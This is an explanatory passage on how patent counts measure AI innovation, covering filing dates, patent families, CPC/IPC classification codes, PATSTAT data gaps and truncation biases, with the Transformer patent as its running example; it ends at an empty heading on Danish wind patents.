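# Patent counts as a measure of AI and robotics innovation: classification codes, country assignment and known biases

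## What a patent record contains and what a count of patents claims to measure

A patent is a legal right to stop others from making or using an invention for a limited number of years. A government office grants it after examining whether the invention is new and potentially useful, and in exchange the inventor must describe publicly how it works. Patent offices have published these documents in a fairly regular form for well over a century, which makes them easy to count, and economists have long used the counts to measure innovation.

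Governments, research institutes and newspapers often cite counts of artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics patents to say which countries lead and how fast the field is growing. For example, *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) counted patents from 1980 to 2019 and concluded that AI and AI-equipped robotics developed more closely together in China than in the United States. To judge such a conclusion, a reader needs to know what a patent record contains and why people believe that the number of records tracks the amount of invention.

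### From first filing to grant

Google, for example, sought patents on the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. Its researchers described the design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The European Patent Office (EPO) records the patent filings under the title *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2023). Google made the first filing at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) on 23 May 2017, twenty days before the paper appeared.

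That filing was a provisional application, a cheap placeholder that the USPTO neither examines nor publishes. The first application for an invention, provisional or not, is its priority filing, and examiners use its date to judge whether the invention was new. An applicant who files for the same invention elsewhere within twelve months can claim the earlier date for the later applications, as the EPO (2017) explains. Google added a second provisional application in August 2017 and filed an international application on 23 May 2018, at the end of the twelve months. An international application keeps open the option of seeking patents in many countries.

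Offices normally publish an application 18 months after the priority filing, whether or not they have examined it. The Transformer application was published on 29 November 2018, 18 months and six days after its priority filing. Until then no patent database could include it, although the paper had been public for more than 17 months.

An examiner then searches earlier patents and scientific papers and compares them with the application's claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent would cover. The examiner may accept the claims, reject them or make the applicant narrow them. The applicant controls some of this timing. The Canadian office's entry for the Transformer patent by Polosukhin and Vaswani (2023), two of the inventors, dates the request for examination to 30 December 2021 and the patent's issue to 10 October 2023. The USPTO had granted its first patent on the Transformer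 on 22 October 2019, and the EPO granted one on 7 December 2022. The grant year for this 2017 invention therefore depends on the office.

An application is a request, and a grant is an office's decision that the request met its standard. Standards differ considerably between offices. *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, a survey by Griliches (1990), reported that the USPTO granted roughly 65 percent of applications in the 1970s, compared with about 80 percent in the United Kingdom and 35 percent in Germany. In France, the share exceeded 90 percent until the middle of that decade. Griliches attributed this variation largely to differences in the offices' procedures and resources, so the average quality of granted patents differed between countries. An invention can also appear in a country's count of applications but not in its count of grants. For example, the EPO's record of the Transformer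 filings, which runs to mid-2024, lists a published Chinese application but no Chinese grant.

### The fields of the record

The front page of a patent contains nearly everything a statistician uses. The entries in the table below come from *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), the second US patent on the Transformer.

| Field | Entry on this patent | Use in a count |
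|---|---|---|
| Office | USPTO | Filing authority |
| Dates | Priority 23 May 2017; application 3 September 2019; publication 26 December 2019; grant 21 July 2020 | Year |
| Applicant and owner | Google LLC, Mountain View, California | Applicant location |
| Inventors | Eight people, seven in California and one in Toronto | Inventor location |
| Classification codes | G06N 3/08, G06N 3/04, G06N 3/0454 | Technology |
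| Citations | One earlier patent document and about thirty research papers | Links to earlier work; weighting |

Some of these entries need careful interpretation. The only patent document in the citation list is Google's own earlier application for the same invention. Company names are also unreliable, since the listed owner may be a subsidiary, and companies merge and change their names. Griliches warned that adding up patents by the names in the USPTO's computer files could give seriously incomplete totals for a firm. The rest of the patent contains the drawings, the description and the claims, which matter to anyone selecting patents by their wording.

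Google filed several continuations for the Transformer, which are further applications that reuse the original description to claim other aspects of the invention. By mid-2024 the Transformer accounted for eight US applications and five US patents. The EPO's record, which also covers Australia, Brazil, Japan and the other places where Google filed, lists 40 applications and 62 publications.

All of these belong to one patent family, the group of documents that protect one invention. The EPO defines families in two ways. Its *DOCDB simple patent family* is meant to cover one invention. It includes documents with exactly the same priorities, and continuations and divisions (applications split off from an earlier one) always stay with their parent. The 40 applications form a single family under this rule. The *INPADOC extended patent family* is meant to cover one technology, and each member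 needs only one priority in common with one other member. If application A shares a priority with B, and B shares a different one with C, all three are in the same extended family even though A and C have no priority in common.

### Reading a classification code

Examiners give each patent one or more classification codes so that later examiners can find it. The older scheme is the International Patent Classification (IPC), which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) administers. The EPO and the USPTO launched the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC) in 2013 as an extension of the IPC. According to the EPO's *13th CPC Annual Meeting with Offices Classifying in the CPC* (2026), the CPC has about 260,000 codes, compared with 75,000 in the IPC, and 39 offices belong to the CPC system.

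Both schemes are trees. WIPO's *G06N Computing Arrangements Based on Specific Computational Models* (2025) sets out the branch that holds G06N 3/08, one of the codes on the Transformer patent. Read level by level, the code means:

- G: physics
- G06: computing and other forms of calculation
- G06N: computing systems built around a particular kind of model
- G06N 3/00: systems whose model comes from biology
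- G06N 3/02: neural networks
- G06N 3/08: learning methods

The step through 3/02 is easy to miss because the number 3/08 does not show it. The scheme marks depth with dots printed beside each title, and the digits after the slash are only labels. A search for codes that begin with "G06N 3/08" therefore finds backpropagation (3/084) but misses supervised learning (3/09) and reinforcement learning (3/092), although both sit under 3/08 in the tree.

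Offices also differ over which codes fit an invention. For the Transformer, the EPO's record shows that the US and Russian offices assigned 3/08 and the Korean office assigned 3/09. The EPO itself assigned only 3/045, "combinations of networks", which fits the USPTO's *CPC Definition* (2026), where transformers are among the examples for that heading. A search for 3/08 will find the family in a database that pools the codes of all four offices, but not in one that uses only the EPO's codes.

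Codes also change over time. The front page from 2020 has 3/0454, while the later EPO record has 3/045, a code that entered the IPC in January 2023. The EPO and the USPTO revise the CPC several times a year and aim to reclassify the affected documents within a year of each revision. The same search run a few years apart can therefore return different totals for the same past year.

CPC coverage is also uneven. CNIPA's *Thirteenth CPC Annual Meeting* (2026) reports that China's patent office classified 2.00 million new invention applications in both the CPC and the IPC. The office classified 2.91 million new applications for utility models, a shorter and more lightly examined form of protection, in the IPC only. A count that relies on CPC codes will tend to omit these utility models.

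Classification codes describe an invention's technical function, which may have little to do with its industry or purpose. Griliches repeated the economist Jacob Schmookler's example of a subclass for dispensing liquids, in the US scheme of the time, that contained both a water pistol and a holy water dispenser.

### PATSTAT

Most international counts come from PATSTAT, the EPO's statistical database of patent records. The EPO's *Are you new to PATSTAT?* says the database covers over 125 million applications from more than 100 countries. It holds the fields in the table above, along with titles, abstracts and family numbers, and researchers can select and count the records by computer.

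The EPO issues a new edition of PATSTAT twice a year, and careful researchers name the edition they used. Guidetti and colleagues used the spring 2021 edition for series that end in 2019. The quality of the database depends on the data that national offices deliver, and it is particularly weak on first filings like Google's. Roberge (2026), in *Patent and Trademark Indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026*, the technical documentation for a US government statistical report, explains that an unpublished provisional application appears in PATSTAT as an "artificial" record. It has an office, a date and a document type, but no inventors, applicants or codes. A researcher who counts priority filings and discards these artificial records will miss many American inventions.

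### Why economists count patents, and what they assume

Researchers use patent counts mostly because so little else is available. No one can directly observe how much invention goes on in a country. Patents are public, contain technical detail and go back a long way. The EPO's *The PATSTAT product line* dates its earliest records to the mid-19th century. Guidetti and colleagues point out that robotics patents show where the technology originates, while adoption figures show where firms use robots. Griliches saw the appeal of patent statistics but was somewhat wary of it, writing that in a "desert of data" they "loom up as a mirage of wonderful plentitude and objectivity".

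His survey also gives the classic list of problems with patent counts. Some inventions can't be patented, and inventors don't patent all of those that can. The patented ones differ enormously in value, with many minor improvements and a few extremely valuable inventions.

Why count at all, then? The argument is easiest to follow in the small model that Griliches used. Let K be the new, economically valuable knowledge that a firm or country produces, R its research spending, and P the number of its patents:

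K = R + u

P = aK + v

Here u is the luck of research, a is the rate at which knowledge turns into patents, and v is everything else that affects patenting. The key assumption is that inventors patent some random fraction of K. If a is stable and v is unrelated to the other terms, patents rise and fall with invention, and a patent count can serve as a proxy for K even though it misses much of K.

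K cannot be observed, so nobody can test this directly. Griliches tested patents against research spending instead. Substituting the first equation into the second gives P = aR + au + v. The gap between patents and spending therefore has two sources of error, u and v, while the gap between patents and knowledge has only v. If the model holds, patents should follow knowledge more closely than they follow spending.

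In the typical study, differences in research spending accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in patent numbers across firms and industries, but about 30 percent within the same firm over time. Patent counts were therefore a good guide to which firms did more research, but a much weaker guide to whether a firm had become more inventive since the previous year.

Schmookler had earlier tried to use patents to explain US productivity growth, but found little correlation between the two. He ended up treating patents as an index of inventive activity, closer to a measure of effort than of results. That is a more modest and safer claim than newspaper rankings of countries usually make.

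The weak point in comparisons between countries is a, which corresponds to the propensity to patent (the share of inventions for which a firm or industry seeks a patent). If two countries each produce 10,000 AI inventions in a year, but inventors seek patents on 60 percent of them in one country and 30 percent in the other, the counts will be 6,000 and 3,000 despite equal invention. Griliches thought that researchers could handle unpatentable and unpatented inventions by adjusting for industry or studying one sector at a time, and could hope that differences in value average out in large samples. Restricting a count to AI follows his advice on industries but does not correct for the difference in propensity between countries.

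A patent count can also change for reasons inside the patent office. US grants fell in the 1970s, but Griliches traced the fall to tight budgets at the office, so it need not mean that Americans had become less inventive.

He still concluded that patent data were a unique resource for studying technical change. Clancy, in *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?*, similarly describes patents as a biased sample that researchers can use if they adjust for the bias. Companies with at least one patent perform more than 90 percent of US research and development, according to surveys Clancy cites, but manufacturers say they patent only about half of their new products. *Beyond Patents*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, is more critical. It argues that decades of familiarity with these limits have done little to slow the use of patent data, and blames social scientists' fondness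 for large databases.

Anyone counting patents has to make four choices, and each can affect how the Transformer is counted. The first is the unit and date, since the Transformer can be counted as one family from 2017 or as five US grants from 2019 to 2024. The second is which patents belong to the subject, which determines whether the Transformer counts as an AI patent at all. Mistakes here can distort the figures for whole countries. Griliches described US statistics in which Japan appeared to have a fast-growing aircraft industry because the compilers had assigned every engine patent to both cars and aircraft, and nearly all the Japanese engines were for cars. The third is whether to assign each patent to a country by its office, its applicant or its inventors, one of whom in the Transformer's case lived in Toronto. The fourth is whether to give the Transformer family the same weight as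 one that protects a minor improvement.

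## Choosing the unit and the year: applications, grants, families and missing data

Offices around the world published more than 435,000 AI patent families in 2025, according to WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*. For the same year, IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), a release from a patent data company, gives 107,279 AI patents. WIPO counted inventions that had reached publication, whereas IFI CLAIMS counted grants. The two organisations also select AI patents differently.

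### Applications or grants

Applications provide an earlier measure than grants. Offices normally publish applications 18 months after the priority filing, so the timing hardly depends on how fast examiners work. But nobody has yet checked whether the invention is new, so the total includes applications that an office will reject or the applicant will abandon.

Applicants can ask the USPTO not to publish their applications, and Roberge reports that the office publishes only about 70 percent. Others become public only when granted, so nobody knows the number of applications for a given year until at least seven or eight years later. Many application records also lack the applicant's name or country. Roberge's team therefore generally avoids US application statistics and counts grants instead.

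A grant shows that the invention passed examination. Roberge adds that it comes closer to when an invention earns money. However, the grant date depends on how fast the office works. The Indian office takes about five years on average to evaluate an application and has a backlog of hundreds of thousands. Indian residents filed about 19,500 applications there in 2019, and the office granted them about 3,700 patents that year. By 2023, annual grants to Indian applicants had reached 9,239. Some of that rise probably came from the office's efforts to speed up examination rather than from more invention. In Brazil, the count of granted families fell because the office was granting far fewer patents.

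Grants and applications can move in opposite directions. IFI CLAIMS found that US grants for AI were about 7 percent below their 2023 level, while applications for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) had risen sharply over the previous two years. The grants mostly come from applications filed some years earlier.

### Which date to use

The priority date is the closest to the invention, and it is the same whichever office later handles the application. The filing date can be up to a year later when an applicant files abroad. Publication adds further delay, and the grant date also depends on how quickly examiners work.

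The choice of year matters most when filings come in bursts. According to WIPO, the Japanese company SoftBank is the largest owner of patents on generative AI, the systems that produce text, images and other content. SoftBank filed virtually all of its 2,985 generative AI patent families in 2023, but they were published in 2025. In WIPO's count by publication year, Japan's total therefore rises from 398 families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025. A count by filing year would put most of that increase in 2023, and a database that closed at the end of 2024 would miss almost all of it.

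One practical advantage of using publication year is that the count is nearly final as soon as the patent offices have delivered their data, because they can't publish anything more in a year that has ended. Priority year is still better for measuring when people were inventing, but it requires a longer wait.

### One invention at three offices

Suppose a company files an application at the USPTO on 15 November 2021. On 10 November 2022 it files for the same invention at the EPO and at China's office, CNIPA, and claims the American priority date. All three offices publish the application in 2023. The USPTO grants a patent in November 2023 and CNIPA grants one in June 2024, while the EPO is still examining the application in spring 2025. An analyst working at that point could record any of the following:

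| What the analyst counts | Total | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, by filing date | 3 | One in 2021, two in 2022 |
| Applications, by priority date | 3 | 2021 |
| Applications, by publication date | 3 | 2023 |
| Grants, by grant date | 2 | One in 2023, one in 2024 |
| Families, by priority date | 1 | 2021 |
| Families, by date of first grant | 1 | 2023 |

If the EPO grants its patent in 2026, the number of grants rises to three and the number of families stays at one.

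Counting an invention filed in three countries as three is reasonable when measuring how much protection companies seek around the world. A measure of how much they invent should count it once, since otherwise a country gains simply because its companies file the same inventions in more places. Counting patent families, which group the filings for the same invention, does this. Roberge notes that an invention covered by a single patent in one country may need several in another, and counting families also reduces this difference.

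A family still needs a rule for its legal status, because its members can be at different stages. Our World in Data's *Annual patent applications related to artificial intelligence* (2026) republishes an AI series from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET counts a family as granted if any of its documents has become a granted patent, so a grant from the most lenient office is enough. The invention in the example would qualify from November 2023, even if the EPO later refused it.

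### Narrow and wide families

In this example the EPO's two family definitions, the narrow DOCDB and the wide INPADOC, give the same answer, as they usually do. *Insight into different types of patent families*, an OECD paper, found that extended families and several narrower definitions gave identical outcomes for about 75 percent of families with earliest priority dates in the 1990s.

The DOCDB and INPADOC definitions of a patent family give different counts when an applicant keeps adding to an invention. US law allows a "continuation in part", which repeats a substantial portion of an earlier application and adds new material. Unlike an ordinary continuation, it starts a new DOCDB family. The EPO illustrates this with four successive US applications. The first disclosed "wraparound lacing", and the next three added raised ridges, recessed cavities and a floating protector. Together they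 form four DOCDB families but one INPADOC family.

DOCDB is the better unit for counting inventions, since each of those additions was new. INPADOC is useful for counting separate lines of development, or for finding related documents to fill gaps in a record. Roberge's team uses INPADOC families and dates each by its first grant, so a chain of improvements counts once, in the year of the earliest patent, and later improvements are left out of the totals for their own years. Since the continuation in part exists only in US law, using INPADOC families probably lowers the count most for companies that rely heavily on the US patent system.

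### How truncation produces a false decline

Truncation is the apparent fall at the end of a patent series caused by missing records. Its size is easy to work out for PATSTAT's spring 2025 edition, which Roberge used, if we assume that the database includes everything published through March 2025.

Assuming the database closed at the end of March 2025, most inventions first filed after September 2023 were still unpublished, because applications are normally published 18 months after first filing. The priority year 2023 therefore lacks its last three months. If applicants file evenly through the year, the database holds about 75 percent of that year's first filings. It holds very few from 2024. The last complete year is 2022, since applications first filed that December were due for publication by the end of June 2024, which left nine months for the records to arrive. It would still be 2022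 if the database had closed in January 2025.

The effect on a graph can be large. Suppose first filings grow by 20 percent a year:

| Priority year | True number | Number in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2022 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 2023 | 14,400 | 10,800 |

The graph shows a fall of 10 percent in a year when filings actually rose by 20 percent.

The last complete year is different for other units. For US applications, including those that the USPTO publishes only when it grants them, Roberge's lag of seven or eight years puts it at about 2017. For grants counted by grant year, 2024 is complete. Grants counted by priority year are the most misleading, because the count for a given year keeps rising while examiners are still deciding that year's applications. The EPO granted the Transformer patent five and a half years after the priority filing, so at that pace a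 2022 invention would not appear as a European grant until 2027 or 2028.

These choices put the final years of two widely used series three years apart. Our World in Data updated the CSET series on 27 April 2026, but it covers only 2016 to 2021. The 18-month rule alone would have allowed data through 2023, but CSET leaves out the more recent years because some offices take years to publish new filings. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, uses PATSTAT to count grants and reaches 2024. Its total rises from 3,866 AI patents in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024, growing 8.2 percent in the final year.

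The inventions behind the Stanford series may not be as recent as its three-year lead suggests. The first US patent on the Transformer was granted 29 months after the priority filing, and the Canadian one took more than six years. With delays in that range, a patent granted in 2024 could protect an invention first filed between about 2018 and 2022.

The CSET series stops before the boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. An invention first filed after the release that took 29 months to reach a grant would appear in 2025 at the earliest, so the Stanford series can include only inventions that offices granted faster. The boom is much clearer in WIPO's count by publication year, where generative AI families doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. WIPO attributes this surge to research and commercial interest after ChatGPT, which shows up in the count after the usual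 publication lag.

### Estimating the missing years

An analyst can estimate the incomplete years instead of cutting them off, a practice statisticians call nowcasting. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) presents AI patent trends from 2010 to 2023 and includes an annex on nowcasting AI applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), the agreement behind the international applications described earlier.

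*Nowcasting Patent Indicators*, an older OECD working paper, sets out one way to make such estimates for applications at the EPO. Some applicants file there directly, while others file an international application first and decide later whether to take it to the EPO. International applications become public before that decision, so the method estimates the share that goes on to the EPO and applies it to the newest ones. If the share is 60 percent and there are 10,000 new international applications, about 6,000 should reach the EPO, in addition to the direct filings. The paper found that this gave robust figures up to two years before the present, compared with four years without it. Predictions for small countries and emerging economies were much less dependable.

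The 2025 annex instead aims to count the international AI applications themselves, and a rate of transfer to the EPO cannot estimate that number. In general, the simplest estimate for a partly published year is the count so far divided by the share normally visible at that stage. In the table above, 10,800 divided by 0.75 gives the true total of 14,400.

Any such correction assumes that recent applicants behave like earlier ones, which can be badly wrong. No ratio from previous years would have predicted SoftBank's nearly 3,000 generative AI families in 2023. Estimated years are useful for judging a broad trend but are weak evidence that one country has overtaken another, and graphs should mark them clearly.

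### Offices missing from PATSTAT

Some records will not turn up however long an analyst waits, because some national offices do not send the EPO complete data. Roberge lists several notable problems in the spring 2025 edition:

| Office | Problem | Likely effect on the country's count |
|---|---|---|
| India | Data mostly incomplete | Too low |
| Indonesia | No data | Too low |
| Singapore, Malaysia | Data only partly shared since 2020 | Too low, with a false decline after 2020 |
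| Italy | Grant information incomplete, so Roberge used applications | Too high, with a false drop in 2024 |

The gaps usually lower the count for the office's own country, because residents tend to file most of the applications at their national office. India was long an exception because foreign companies such as Qualcomm and Samsung filed most of the applications there, and other offices' records can often cover those inventions. Roberge therefore considers the effect on India's total limited for now. But residents' share of Indian applications rose from about 37 percent in 2019 to 55 percent in 2023, so the same gap will leave out more Indian inventions in future.

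These problems also affect AI rankings that use the same database. Stanford HAI credits India with 0.4 percent of the AI patents granted in 2024, and Singapore with 1.31 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 4.68 for the United States. The figures for India and Singapore are probably too low, but it is impossible to tell from PATSTAT by how much.

The repair to Italy's data uses applications in place of grants. Some applications never become patents, so this overstates Italian invention in every year. It also adds truncation to a series of grants that would otherwise not have it. Many Italian applications from 2024 were still unpublished when the database closed, so Italy's output appears to drop in that year.

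### Artificial priority records

The last kind of missing data affects the United States more than most countries. It comes from the nearly empty "artificial" records that PATSTAT uses for provisional applications and other priority documents that the EPO never received. If an analyst uses the first filing to represent each family and that filing is an artificial record, the analyst cannot tell whether the invention is AI or which country it came from. Dropping the record removes the whole family from the count, including any granted patents.

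Roberge's documentation puts the loss at about 15 percent of all patent families, but also at about 3 million out of 35 million, which is roughly 9 percent. Neither figure is safe to use as a correction factor, and an average would be misleading because the losses are uneven. They fall mainly on the United States and some European countries. In biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, the vast majority of recent families begin with a provisional application.

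Roberge's team replaces the artificial record with the first ordinary patent application that follows it in the family, and treats that application as the priority filing. It supplies the classification codes and the inventors, and other family members can help fill in a country that is still missing.

A count by priority year that uses this repair should take only the codes from the later application and keep the date of the artificial record. If it takes the later date too, the Transformer moves from 2017 to 2018, and many other American inventions that began with a provisional application also move to a later year. Roberge's figures avoid this shift because they use the year of the first grant.

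## Selecting AI patents by classification code

Most studies would count the Transformer patent as an AI patent because examiners gave it codes from G06N, the branch that includes neural networks. Many other AI inventions are harder to find. Neither the IPC nor the CPC groups all AI in one place, so anyone selecting patents by code has to assemble a list from several parts of the scheme. Guidetti and colleagues also point out that AI patents have no universally accepted definition.

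Precision and recall measure how well a list of codes identifies AI patents. Precision is the share of the selected patents that concern AI, and recall is the share of all AI patents that the list selects. Suppose there are 1,000 AI patents, and a list selects 800 patents, of which 680 concern AI. Its precision is 85 percent (680 out of 800) and its recall is 68 percent (680 out of 1,000). Adding codes usually raises recall and lowers precision.

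The table gives a reasonable starting list under the 2026 version of the CPC. The right-hand column involves some judgement, since people disagree about what counts as AI.

| Code | What it covers | Treatment in an AI count |
|---|---|---|
| G06N 3/00 | Neural networks, evolutionary algorithms, artificial life, computing with DNA or living cells | Include, except 3/002, 3/061 and 3/123 (biological hardware) |
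| G06N 5/00 | Expert systems, knowledge graphs, logical inference, heuristic search | Include |
| G06N 7/00 | Probabilistic networks, fuzzy logic, chaos models | Include, except 7/08 (chaos models) |
| G06N 10/00 | Quantum computing | Leave out |
| G06N 20/00 | Machine learning outside neural networks | Include |
| G06V | Recognising what an image or video shows | Include 10/70; other groups hold cameras and lighting as well |
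| G06F 18/00 | Pattern recognition in general | Include |
| G06T | General image processing and graphics | Include only groups about machine learning, such as 5/60 |
| G10L | Speech and audio processing | Include speech recognition (15/00) and speaker recognition (17/00) |
| G06F 40/00 | Natural language | Include, except 40/10 (text formatting and editing) |
| Y10S 706 | AI under the former US scheme | Use only for older US patents |

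### Inside G06N

The quickest search takes everything in G06N, but the subclass also includes much that is not AI. The USPTO defines it as computing that is not based on the traditional mathematical model of a computer. That includes quantum computers, which have had their own group, G06N 10/00, since 2019. The group covers the hardware that holds quantum bits, methods for correcting their errors and languages for programming quantum computers. Counting all of G06N would therefore overstate the number of AI patents from a country with a strong quantum industry.

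The safest correction is to drop patents whose only qualifying code is in 10/00. Dropping every patent with a quantum code would also remove relevant AI patents, because group 10/60 includes quantum machine learning, and some of those patents will have a machine learning code as well.

The title of 20/00, "Machine learning", is also misleading. When the learning happens inside a neural network, examiners should use 3/08 and leave out 20/00. The group is therefore mainly for other techniques, such as support vector machines and ensembles of learners, and for machine learning in general. The second US patent on the Transformer has three G06N codes, none from 20/00. A graph of "machine learning patents" based on 20/00 alone would miss much of deep learning, which uses the many-layered neural networks behind most of the recent progress.

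Group 3/00 covers biological models of every kind, including neural networks, computers made from DNA and living neurons on a chip. It also covers simulated life (3/006), for which the USPTO's examples range from ant colony algorithms to the metaverse. Restricting the search to the neural network branch, 3/02, removes the DNA computers and simulated life, but also the evolutionary algorithms under 3/12. The living neurons (3/061) are inside that branch, so the analyst has to exclude them separately.

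Groups 5/00 and 7/00 contain much of what people meant by AI before neural networks became dominant. Group 5/00 covers expert systems, automatic theorem proving and decision trees, which are still common in machine learning. It also covers shortest-path algorithms, which many people would call ordinary computing. Group 7/00 includes Bayesian networks and fuzzy logic. A long historical series needs both groups, because without them it would show almost no AI in the 1980s.

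One patent can also belong to several groups. If an application describes both the structure of a neural network and a way to train it, examiners should classify it under both 3/04 and 3/08. Adding the group totals would count it twice, so the analyst should merge the lists and count each patent or family once.

### Vision, speech, language and the old US tag

The code for an image-related invention depends on whether it identifies what an image shows, such as whose face it is. If it does, it belongs in G06V. If a method only divides an image into regions or calibrates a camera, the USPTO places it in G06T. An AI system that sharpens blurred photographs therefore belongs in G06T, even if it uses the same kind of neural network as a face recogniser.

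G06V covers the whole recognition process, starting with image capture, so it includes groups for lenses, mirrors, light sources and sensor layout. Group 10/70, which covers recognition by pattern matching or machine learning, selects AI patents more precisely. Examiners should assign it to these techniques even when they also assign a code for a specific use, such as fingerprint recognition, so the narrower search should miss few relevant patents.

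G06T is too broad to include in full because it also covers computer graphics and 3D modelling. It is better to select only the codes specific to machine learning, such as G06T 5/60, for improving or restoring images with machine learning, and the indexing code G06T 2207/20084, for image analysis that uses neural networks.

The speech and language codes also need narrowing. G10L covers audio compression, which has little to do with AI, and G06F 40/00 includes fonts and page layout. Even the narrower group for speech recognition, G10L 15/00, includes older statistical systems, so it suits a count of AI tasks better than a count of AI techniques. For techniques, the better choice is its subgroup G10L 15/16, which is limited to systems that use neural networks.

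Y10S 706 comes from class 706, "Data processing: artificial intelligence", in the classification that the USPTO used before the CPC. It is the closest the CPC has to a single code for all of AI. However, the old US classes are not available after 2015, according to Roberge, so the tag can add older patents but very few new ones. Including it in a long series would raise the early American figures but barely change the later ones, which could make the United States appear to lose ground to other countries.

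### Who assigns the codes

The main advantage of this method over keyword searches is that patent offices choose the codes. At the USPTO, specialists in each technology assign them, according to *AI Skills for Life and Work*, a study for the UK government (Bosworth and Cardenas Rubio, 2026). An applicant does not get a G06N code just by adding "AI-powered" to the title of an ordinary invention.

Each classification code on a patent records either *invention information*, which describes what is new, or *additional information*, which describes other details that might help later searches. Suppose a company patents a surgical tool that uses a standard neural network to find the edge of a tumour. The examiner would classify the tool under surgery as invention information, and could add a neural network code as additional information.

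Counting only invention codes excludes the surgical tool and comes closer to measuring new AI techniques. Counting additional-information codes as well includes the tool and captures some uses of AI. Examiners have to classify the invention but have more discretion over additional information, so the broader count depends more on each office's habits. The CPC also has codes that examiners can use only as additional information, including G06T 2207/20084, all of Y10S and, according to Patent Classification Explorer's *G06V Image or Video Recognition or Understanding*, one branch of G06V. An analyst who filters for invention codes will lose all of these, possibly without noticing.

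Offices also differ in how fully they apply the CPC. The EPO and the USPTO use it for all their patents, whereas China's office doesn't apply it to utility models. Japan's office has its own detailed scheme, the File Index, which extends the IPC, and a second set of search terms called F-terms. Japanese examiners can search with those, so they have less need for the CPC.

A Japanese invention that is also filed in the United States will get CPC codes there, and a count by patent family can use them. An invention filed only in Japan may have no CPC codes, or only codes that someone converted from the Japanese ones. A CPC search is therefore likely to undercount inventions that Japanese companies file only at home. Searching for the equivalent IPC codes as well reduces this undercount considerably. The main groups of G06N are the same in both schemes, but the IPC has no equivalent for indexing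 codes such as G06T 2207/20084.

### When the codes change

Several of the codes in the table are recent. G06N 20/00 entered the IPC in 2019. An older definition in the USPTO's *G06N Computer Systems Based on Specific Computational Models* shows that examiners previously put learning systems in general at G06N 99/005, within a group for subject matter that other groups didn't cover.

The classification code for image recognition has changed more than once. Image recognition used to fall under G06K 9/00, along with other kinds of pattern recognition. The new subclass G06V was split from G06K in 2022, according to Patent Classification Explorer's online guide *AI and Machine Learning Patent Classification*. General pattern recognition moved to G06F 18/00 in January 2023.

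When patent offices introduce a new code, they also reclassify old documents. Otherwise, each new code would create a false boom in patent counts. Patent Classification Explorer counts 18,050 G06V filings for 2018, four years before the code existed, and 101,211 for 2023. Analysts can therefore use today's codes to study earlier years.

Patent offices take time to reclassify older documents under a new code, and counts based on that code can distort the trend until they finish. Suppose companies file 10,000 image recognition applications in 2020 and 10,000 in 2022, but offices have moved only 70 percent of the 2020 documents to the new code. A search for that code finds 7,000 applications in 2020 and 10,000 in 2022, an apparent rise of 43 percent even though the number filed was the same.

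The CPC scheme carries warnings on groups whose reclassification is unfinished. The February 2023 scheme still described some G06V groups as "incomplete pending reclassification" of documents from G06F 18/00, more than a year after G06V opened. The USPTO's *CPC Notice of Changes 1573* (2024) lists G06T 5/60, the group for improving images with machine learning, as a new destination for documents from G06T 5/00. The warning on the new group stayed for 28 months, until 1 May 2026 (CPC, 2026), well over the one year that the EPO and the USPTO aim for.

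While a warning is in force, the official advice is to search both the old group and the new one. This restores recall, but for G06T 5/60 it would also bring in patents on every older way of sharpening an image. An analyst who needs a precise count may do better to wait until reclassification is complete. In the notices of changes, a project number ending in "-F" marks a revision that has reached this stage, according to the USPTO's *Compilation of Changes to the CPC Scheme Between 2021.08 and 2022.01* (2022).

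Completed reclassification still leaves some problems:

- **Old code lists stop working.** Guidetti and colleagues took their codes from lists that WIPO and the UK's Intellectual Property Office issued in 2019. Anyone who reuses a list of that age on current data must first translate any codes that have since moved, such as those in G06K 9/00.
- **Published graphs stay as they were.** Comparing a graph from 2021 with one from 2026 requires the code list, the version of the scheme and the edition of the database behind each.
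- **Documents move only from the groups named in the revision.** Offices filled G06T 5/60 from G06T 5/00. They did not look through old patents on X-ray machines for neural networks that nobody had coded at the time.

### AI filed under medicine, vehicles and chemistry

Searches by classification code can also miss new AI patents. Under the USPTO's rules for G06N, an invention that uses a neural network without describing the network itself belongs "in the relevant application field only". A diagnostic system may go under health informatics, and a driving system under vehicle control. A search limited to G06N will miss both, even when examiners follow the rules.

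Bosworth and Cardenas Rubio searched the text of US patent documents for 41 words and phrases, which gives some idea of how much AI lies outside the obvious codes. They found AI in 5.2 percent of the documents in 2014 and 20.3 percent in 2023, including patents in surgery, vehicles and robotics. They found concentrations of AI in five of the eight broad sections of the classification they examined, the strongest being physics (which includes computing) and electricity. Convolutional neural networks, common in image recognition, were rare in many fields but extremely important in certain areas of chemistry.

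The search terms include "algorithm", which appears in many patents that have nothing to do with AI, so 20.3 percent is probably too high. The spread across fields is better evidence than the exact share, and it shows why a code list confined to computing will miss relevant patents if the aim is to count every use of AI.

Classification codes can also include neighbouring technology that is not AI, such as the quantum computers in G06N or the camera lenses in G06V. Analysts can reduce this error by choosing narrower codes. It is much harder to recover missing patents that apply AI in other fields, because adding all of health informatics or vehicle control would bring in many patents with no AI in them. Most researchers who want these applications therefore combine codes with keywords.

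Low recall would matter less in international comparisons if it were the same for every country, but it depends on what each country's companies do. Imagine two countries with 1,000 real AI patents each. In country A, 800 concern AI techniques and 200 apply AI in another field. In country B, the figures are 400 and 600. A code search catches 90 percent of the patents on techniques and 20 percent of the applications:

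| | Techniques found | Applications found | Total found | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 720 | 40 | 760 | 1,000 |
| Country B | 360 | 120 | 480 | 1,000 |

Country A appears to have 58 percent more AI patents, although the two countries are equal.

### Denmark's wind patents

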